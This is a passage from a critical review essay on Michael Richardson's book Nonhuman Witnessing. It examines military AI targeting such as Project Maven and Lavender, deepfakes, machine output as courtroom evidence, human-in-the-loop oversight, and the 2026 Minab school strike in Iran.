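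Google helped develop the software. The website Gizmodo reported this on 6 March 2018, and about three months of protest followed. According to Best Practice AI's *The US Department of Defense aims at increasing drone effectiveness*, 4,000 employees signed a petition and a dozen resigned. In June Google announced that it would not renew the contract, which ran until March 2019, so its work did not stop at once. Richardson gets this timeline wrong, writing that word spread inside the company in June 2018, that Gizmodo published the story a week later, and that Google withdrew within days.

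His main criticism is of Maven's training data. Video of real threats was scarce, so the project reportedly generated artificial scenes, as Forensic Architecture did. Richardson bases this on one report in a trade publication, and the data remain secret. Whoever builds such a scene has to decide how dangerous people look and behave. In Afghanistan, where many men carry guns, American forces already used "military-aged males" as a default category. Software trained on that assumption could mark a meeting of elders as a threat. Richardson points to Datta Khel in Pakistan, where a drone strike on such a meeting killed forty-four people in 2011. He concludes that systems like Maven might "bear false witness" because their training builds in assumptions about race and gender.

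Datta Khel shows that the prejudice existed, but the strike happened six years before Maven began, so it cannot show that Maven's software learned that prejudice. Suchman offers more direct evidence, reporting that people hand-labelled 150,000 images for the first training set and that one of the labels was "ISIS pickup truck". An image of a pickup truck doesn't show the driver's allegiance, so the labellers must have inferred it from something else. The network would learn whatever visible features went with their guesses, and a test with the same labels would count those guesses as correct.

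The best-documented example of an assumption about gender comes from Lavender, an Israeli system. According to Suchman's summary of reporting by the journalist Yuval Abraham, Lavender scored people in Gaza from 1 to 100 by their resemblance to known militants and marked some 37,000 as probable fighters. One of Abraham's sources said he spent about twenty seconds on each target, to confirm that it was a man.

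The labels are a more important difference between Maven and Triple Chaser than the use of synthetic data, which Forensic Architecture warns is likely to introduce unforeseen biases. Anyone with a spent canister can compare it with Triple Chaser's computer model, but there is no such check for Maven's label "threat". Richardson's charge would be weak if Maven had only labelled trucks as trucks, whether the pictures were real or synthetic.

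Maven has since become a much larger system, which the Washington think tank CSIS describes in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* The data company Palantir replaced Google as the main partner and built a platform that combines drone video, satellite images, intercepted signals and other sources on one map. Potential targets appear in yellow boxes. A user can select one, compare the available aircraft or weapons by distance and fuel, order a strike and watch the result without changing systems. In exercises, about twenty people matched the performance of an Iraq War targeting cell of more than two thousand.

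Language models now help analysts look for patterns in thousands of these detections. Anthropic's Claude was the first such model in the system. In 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after it refused to drop limits on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

In March 2026 the Pentagon decided to make the Maven Smart System a permanent budgeted programme. CSIS reports that the system helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran. By September it had more than 100,000 users (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The Pentagon's AI chief said it had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*). In October the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available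 service-wide*).

Human analysts are still responsible for checking the software's labels. CSIS says the platform can speed up targeting without loss of rigour, but offers no error rates to support this. The Brennan Center's *Business of Military AI* reports that the Pentagon has sharply cut its testing of major weapons systems and its work on the risk to civilians. The public therefore cannot know whether labels like "ISIS pickup truck" are still in use.

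### Deepfakes

Richardson's third case is the deepfake, a video in which software has replaced a person's face or voice. The name comes from a Reddit user who in 2017 put an actress's face into a pornographic video, and nearly all documented deepfakes have targeted women in this way. Richardson says the most effective ones come from generative adversarial networks, or GANs. In a GAN, one network produces images and a second classifies images as real or generated. Training improves both until the second can no longer distinguish the two.

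Two technical details need correcting. Richardson credits GANs to researchers at Google Brain in 2014, but Ian Goodfellow and colleagues invented them at the University of Montreal, and Goodfellow joined Google afterwards. Richardson also explains how someone would make the actress's video with a GAN, which suggests that the first face-swaps used one. The Reddit user's account, which Richardson quotes, describes a simpler method, without the second network that a GAN uses to evaluate results. The user distorted pictures of one face and trained a network to restore them. When he fed in another person's face, the network processed it like another distorted picture and rebuilt it as the face it had learned.

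These errors do little damage to Richardson's argument. It is harder to see why he counts deepfakes as witnessing at all, even false witnessing. A deepfake conveys a claim about the world and may provoke a violent response, but the event it shows never happened, so there was nothing to register. The term in his section heading, "false testimony", is more accurate, because a false account doesn't require any witnessing. Deepfakes also cast doubt on footage of real events. Richardson reports that the human rights organisation WITNESS worries most that people will be unable to prove that a genuine video is genuine.

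### Smoke alarms and land mines

Richardson's test for algorithmic witnessing is whether software produces "claims to know the world that demand response". A smoke alarm easily passes, because its noise amounts to a claim that there is smoke and a demand that everyone in the building leave. If passing this test is enough, we learn very little about Maven by calling it a witness.

A land mine registers a footstep and explodes when the pressure passes a threshold. It makes no claim to anyone, and its victim has no chance to respond, so it seems to fail the test. But the drone at Zaporizhzhia also fails, because nobody received its detection before it attacked. Richardson could reply that the drone's recognition software made a claim to its steering software, but then a mine's pressure plate makes the same sort of claim to its detonator. He has to accept the mine as a witness or stop counting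 the autonomous drone as one, although it is one of the clearest examples of a witness-perpetrator.

He could require the system to have learned its categories from examples. That would exclude the mine and the smoke alarm but include a spam filter. It would also make algorithmic witnessing quite different from the witnessing he finds in the soil at Maralinga, since soil doesn't learn. Elsewhere he suggests that a drone's algorithms witness because they register the world "to violent ends". That criterion excludes the spam filter, but it includes the mine and leaves out Triple Chaser, whose makers wanted to expose violence.

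Richardson prefers to say that perceiving and witnessing lie on a continuum, and that the setting turns perceiving into witnessing. This fits his two main cases well. In both, the neural network produces only a score. In Maven, officials asked for alerts, and the rules of engagement determine what may follow from an alert. In Mtriage, a high score colours part of a video's timeline red, and a researcher may click on it. The demand for a response therefore comes from the people and procedures around the software. Richardson largely accepts this when he says that the witness is the whole arrangement, but the claim that algorithms are witnesses is then less radical than it first sounds.

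It also weakens his case for refusing a checklist. He argues that a checklist would hide the differences between media and settings, which is a good reason not to apply the same conditions to soil, cameras and software. But he still needs to explain why one machine qualifies as a witness and another doesn't. Even if the boundary is vague, some machines should clearly fall outside it. Richardson especially needs such clear cases because he wants the word "witness" to imply responsibility, and it can't do that if it applies to any device with a sensor.

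A looser rule would cover his military and human rights cases. A machine, together with the people around it, could count as a witness when it sorts what it registers into categories that people might have drawn differently, and when violence or a remedy for it depends on the result. This rule would include Maven, Triple Chaser and the Zaporizhzhia drone but exclude smoke alarms, spam filters and deepfakes. An anti-tank mine, which explodes under the weight of a vehicle but not of a person, would be a borderline case.

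## Testimony, evidence and responsibility when machines witness

A court needs to know whether to believe a machine's output and whom to question about it, but it does not need to decide whether the machine is a witness in Richardson's sense. Richardson thinks both of the court's questions come late. In his view, witnessing happens first and produces both the evidence and the witness, so it is a mistake to start with the person on the stand.

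This order is obvious in one sense, because Triple Chaser's classifier scores a picture of a tear gas grenade long before any lawyer sees it. But Richardson means that the scoring helps turn the picture into evidence, which is harder to accept. If nobody had wanted to know who was buying the grenades, the picture would have received the same score but would not have been evidence of anything.

Richardson concedes that courts may require a human expert to vouch for a classifier's accuracy and explain how it works, but he adds "for now", which suggests the requirement may be temporary. He compares the classifier to the photograph, which gradually gained acceptance as a form of witnessing and testimony. This comparison gives him little support, because after more than a century of photographs in court, American judges still expect someone to show that a picture is what the lawyer says it is,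 or that the camera was working properly.

### Machine output in American courts

The legal scholar Andrea Roth, in *Machine Testimony* (2017), had already argued that courts should sometimes treat machines as witnesses. She reasoned that jurors who accept the result of a breath test or a DNA-matching program rely on the machine's credibility much as they would rely on a person's. Roth thinks machines can fail in ways comparable to a human witness who lies, speaks unclearly or misjudges what happened, because a designer can build a machine to give false results, its output can be misleading, and its analysis can be unsound.

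A machine cannot take an oath or answer a lawyer's questions, so Roth proposes other safeguards, including access to the program before trial, rules for how people operate it, and corroboration for some kinds of output. She also argues that a machine can count as a witness under the Sixth Amendment, which gives defendants the right to confront the witnesses against them.

Roth's use of the word "witness" therefore gives a defendant something to demand. Richardson accepts that military drones and their software may be "hostile witnesses", the legal term for witnesses whom even the side that called them may cross-examine. He doesn't explain how anyone would cross-examine a drone, but Roth's tests would be a good place to start. However, her approach helps only when a machine's output reaches a court, and the Predator's video from Uruzgan never became public.

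In 2025 the American federal judiciary proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707, which would have required machine-generated evidence offered without an expert to meet the reliability standards for expert testimony. The draft exempted simple scientific instruments, so it separated thermometers from classifiers, a kind of boundary Richardson declines to set.

The proposal has since failed or come close to failing. In an abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), the law professor Jeffrey Bellin writes that it did not survive public comment. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as still "inching toward mothballing" the project. It reports worries about the burden on lawyers, the slow pace of rule-making and the difficulty of defining AI.

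Bellin thinks existing American rules are mostly adequate, because experts must already show that their AI tools are reliable. But he identifies a gap for ordinary witnesses, since no rule squarely stops a police officer from telling a jury that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was guilty. Machine output can therefore reach a jury without the expert Richardson expected courts to require, which makes the output harder to challenge.

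### The human in the loop

Armed forces often answer questions about responsibility by pointing to a person. A human "in the loop" must approve each action before the system takes it. A human "on the loop" supervises and can step in, while a system with its human "off the loop" runs without direct oversight. Richardson accepts that these distinctions help the campaign to ban lethal autonomous weapons, but he thinks they distract from a wider trend, in which armed forces remove people from their systems because people are slow. The media scholars Jeremy Packer and Joshua Reeves call this a "preventive humanectomy".

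In *Military AI is Even Worse Than You Think*, a talk for Australia's Festival of Dangerous Ideas, Richardson argued that the person still involved in the decision is a weak safeguard. He said that people tend to trust technology and believe statistics, and that in war they prefer acting to waiting. The machine then becomes an excuse to act and moves responsibility "away from the people who are meant to exercise judgment".

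One of Richardson's examples was COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending. It rated Brisha Borden, an 18-year-old black woman charged with theft after riding a scooter a couple of blocks, as a much higher risk than Vernon Prater, a 41-year-old white man who had served five years for armed robbery. Borden did not reoffend, but Prater later robbed an electronics warehouse. The two cases show that the program could be badly wrong, but Richardson doesn't say what any judge did with either score, so they don't show that judges deferred to it.

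In discussing Gaza, Richardson quoted a source who told the Israeli magazine +972 that the air force had bombed all the houses the source's unit had marked, and that "we didn't go through them one by one". Richardson said AI was proposing more targets more quickly, and so expanding what he called a genocide. He urged his audience to make military AI an election issue, and said his own university was among those whose research helps advance it.

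Richardson relies on human judgement more in the talk than in the book. In the talk, he says that people understand the world through experience and feel the consequences of their decisions, while machines only calculate. In the book, he warns against treating the reasoning individual as the solution to autonomous violence. The Uruzgan case supports this warning, because many people were watching and their experience did not stop one of them from taking prayer as a sign of the Taliban. The two positions are compatible if Richardson means that human judgement matters but adding one person at the end of the process does little to restore it.

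### Louise Amoore on giving an account

Richardson takes his philosophical argument from Louise Amoore, a political geographer who studies algorithms. When nobody can explain why a program reached its result, people usually ask for a human who can explain the decision instead. Amoore replies that humans cannot fully explain themselves either, and that algorithms draw attention to a problem that already existed.

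She also doubts that "the human" in the loop is a single person. The data that train a system come from many people's actions, and their later behaviour feeds back into it. Whoever approves a strike is responding to what all these people have done, usually without knowing it.

Amoore illustrates the problem with the random forest, a method that combines the answers of many decision trees. Each tree classifies a case through a series of yes-or-no questions. Suppose 70 out of 100 trees classify a man's phone records as suspicious. His score is 0.7, and if the threshold is 0.6, he becomes a possible target. An engineer could print out all 100 routes to that score and still have no single reason to give the man's family. Amoore is concerned that the score leaves out everything else his movements might have meant.

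Richardson concludes that neither people nor computers can account for themselves or for each other. Neither can give a complete account, but assigning blame doesn't require one. A court trying a driver who hit a pedestrian needs to know whether he was drunk and whether he was looking at the road, but not his full psychology. An investigator can ask a drone pilot what he knew at 5:36 and compare his answer with the transcript. The pilot can also apologise, lose his job or go to prison, which a random forest cannot. Amoore's comparison therefore holds for explanation but not for blame. Richardson may agree, since he says he wants to shift attention from human actors without "doing away with human responsibility".

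### Kynan Tan's *Computer Learns Automation*

If neither people nor programs can explain themselves fully, publishing a program's code is not enough to hold anyone to account. Richardson therefore wants people to witness algorithms by paying attention to what they do, how they learn and whom they affect. His main example is *Computer Learns Automation* (2020), an artwork by Kynan Tan shown at the Art Gallery of South Australia.

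On three screens, three programs learn simulated jobs. One drives a taxi, one controls a robot arm that moves boxes between conveyor belts, and one moves crosshairs over mountains and fires missiles at human figures. Tan slowed the training so that the programs would become competent over the hundred days of the exhibition. The screens track the number of attempts, the scores, and the boxes moved or casualties inflicted.

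The programs use proximal policy optimization, a training method from OpenAI. A "policy" is a rule that gives each possible action a probability. After a batch of attempts, training raises the probability of actions that brought more reward than expected and lowers the probability of those that brought less. A large change can ruin what the program has already learned, so the method limits the benefit of each change. It divides an action's new probability by its old one and stops counting any gain once the result passes a limit, commonly 1.2. If the drone program fired in a certain situation 10 percent of the time and firing brought more reward than expected, that round of training would count no gain from raising the probability above 12 percent.

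A visitor sees a body where the program has only a group of pixels that leads to a reward. Richardson finds this gap unsettling and says visitors can only be partial "cowitnesses", since nobody could watch all three screens for a hundred days. Because the casualty count goes up in the same way as the box count, a viewer may realise that somebody had to define success for each program. A printout of the code probably would not convey this.

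Tan built these simulations himself, however, so they cannot show what a real targeting system has learned. The campaign against Robodebt, which Richardson also mentions, did more for the people affected. Australia's government used this automated system to demand repayments from people on welfare until the journalist Asher Wolf and other campaigners forced it to stop. People who received the demands could say what was wrong with the claims even if they did not understand the software.

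### The politics of the coda

Richardson's coda, written during the COVID-19 pandemic, describes the politics he hopes will follow. He adopts the idea of a "pluriverse" from the anthropologists Marisol de la Cadena and Mario Blaser, who draw on a slogan of Mexico's Zapatista movement about a world in which many worlds fit. In a pluriverse, different ways of living and knowing coexist, and none sets the terms for the rest. Some Indigenous worlds, for example, include mountains and lakes as beings in their own right. Richardson thinks nonhuman witnessing could help such worlds communicate without first having to agree.

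Richardson doesn't want to give machines rights, and he thinks that rights for rivers, though worthwhile, would leave the existing political order in place. He also declines to offer a blueprint, because he thinks settling the details now would rule out futures nobody can yet imagine. He admits that setting priorities between worlds and resolving conflicts that could be lethal will be an immense challenge.

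Richardson's account leaves out how to decide who speaks for a nonhuman witness. He praises New Zealand's recognition of the Whanganui River, which he describes as an attribution of sentience, but the 2017 law made the river a legal person. The law also provides for two people to speak for the river, one nominated by Māori tribes with interests in it and one by the Crown. That arrangement may be the sort of conventional politics Richardson wants to move beyond, but it settles who may speak for the river. In his coda, he says that uranium at Maralinga communicates with the people there, but he does not say whose interpretation should prevail if the Traditional Owners and a government laboratory disagree.

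He also writes that justice "isn't made by enforced transparencies and disclosures". He takes this from the Martinican writer Édouard Glissant, who defended people's right to opacity, or not to make themselves fully understandable to others. This right is a valuable protection for people whom colonial governments counted and classified, but it does not entitle a military to keep its files closed. Richardson's own account of Uruzgan depends on an enforced disclosure, because the American Civil Liberties Union obtained the Army's report of more than two thousand pages through a freedom of information request. He does not want to protect military secrecy, but his principle needs an exception for powerful institutions.

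### Who gets heard and who gets blamed

Madiha Tahir complains that the relatives of people killed by drones go unheard. Part of Richardson's reply concerns the places where those relatives do testify. Human rights groups and tribunals expect a factual story in a familiar form, so accounts of drone strikes come to resemble accounts of torture or forced migration. A villager can describe the explosion but not the software that selected the house.

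Richardson is right about this gap, but filling it could make Tahir's problem worse. The missing details are mostly in military records, which survivors do not control. If an account of a strike seems incomplete without sensor logs, the armed forces gain more influence over what the public can know. Forensic Architecture avoids this by working from activists' footage and spent canisters. Richardson's argument is less open to this problem when the nonhuman material comes from such sources.

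Another worry is that if machines have agency, a commander can blame them. Richardson answers that he does not want to give algorithms the political standing of a human witness or deny people a central role. He makes a similar complaint about the term "Anthropocene", which in his view spreads the blame for ecological damage across all of humanity and hides who caused it and who profited. His own description of drone warfare runs the same risk, because it extends from the pilot to undersea cables and lithium mines. To assign responsibility within such a network, he would need to identify who could have stopped a strike, and his concepts don't help much with that.

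The political theorist Elke Schwarz, in *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI* (2026), thinks that moral responsibility depends on a relation between persons. She traces the word "responsibility" to Latin terms for pledging something in return, and takes it to mean answering to those whom an action affects, as human beings and not as data points. This is very close to the idea of address and response that Richardson took from Kelly Oliver, but Richardson extends that idea to machines.

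Schwarz and Richardson both distrust technical fixes. Schwarz argues that discussions of "responsible AI" focus on whether a weapon meets legal requirements, although lawful acts can still be wrong. She would rather ask whether present choices are likely to lead to a more violent future. Her account is better for deciding who owes a bereaved family an answer, because only people can give one. Richardson's is more useful for finding out how a decision took shape before it reached the person who approved it.

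*Review of Michael Richardson's Nonhuman Witnessing* praises the range of his cases, including the way he sets surveillance technology beside art that criticises it. The reviewer mainly asks where any witnessing can "stake its claim" when people increasingly distrust science, courts and the news, and answers that ambiguity can be productive for resistance. That may be true of an artwork, but ambiguity can also help an army avoid blame for an air strike.

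### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war in Iran, an American strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. A United Nations mission reported 157 deaths and said there were grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The school stood next to a Revolutionary Guards naval base and had once been part of it. Chennamkulath (2026), in *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, says the basic problem was a military intelligence record that nobody had adequately updated after the site changed.

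The role of AI is less certain. American forces were using the Maven Smart System, and according to EconoTimes, Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school as a target. The Pentagon had not published its inquiry as of October. The headline of IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) goes further than the article's own summary of the inquiry, which lists reliance on Palantir's software along with outdated intelligence and cuts to the staff who work on preventing civilian harm.

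Palantir denies there is any evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). David Petraeus, a retired American general, said he believed a human had made the final decision, but offered no evidence. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also said that a human makes the final decision, and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026).

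The speed of the campaign makes careless checking plausible. The first day's total averages more than one target every 86 seconds, and O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports 13,000 targets within a month. Former officials told him that the systems largely did what they were programmed to do, and that the people behind them may have been unable to keep up. But these figures don't show how long anyone spent on the school, because planners can choose targets well before a war begins.

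If Bloomberg's report is correct, the Minab case supports Richardson's doubts about the human in the loop. An officer who approved Maven's recommendation would have been relying on a system that treated a school as a naval base. Palantir's denial could also be true, since software can work as intended and still pass on an old mistake, perhaps making it look more reliable by showing the target on a modern screen.

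The case gives less support to the idea that the machine was a witness. In *The Treachery of Machine Realism* (2026), a review of Trevor Paglen's book on machine images, Kyle Sossamon argues that machines, not people, "saw" the targets before the strike, and suggests that object-recognition software had helped determine how the site was classified. But the reported failure is the more ordinary one of a file that still listed a school as a naval base. A file does not see anything, and somebody had the job of correcting this one. Saying that machines saw the school makes that person easier to overlook.

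An investigation would need to establish who last reviewed the record, who cut the civilian-harm staff, what Maven displayed, and who approved the strike. Richardson's approach gives a good reason to include the database and the display, and Schwarz's gives a reason to insist that officials answer to the families. Both reasons hold whether or not Maven counts as a witness. After Uruzgan, Gregory could use the Army's file to trace the sightings of children minute by minute, but the public has no comparable record for Minab.
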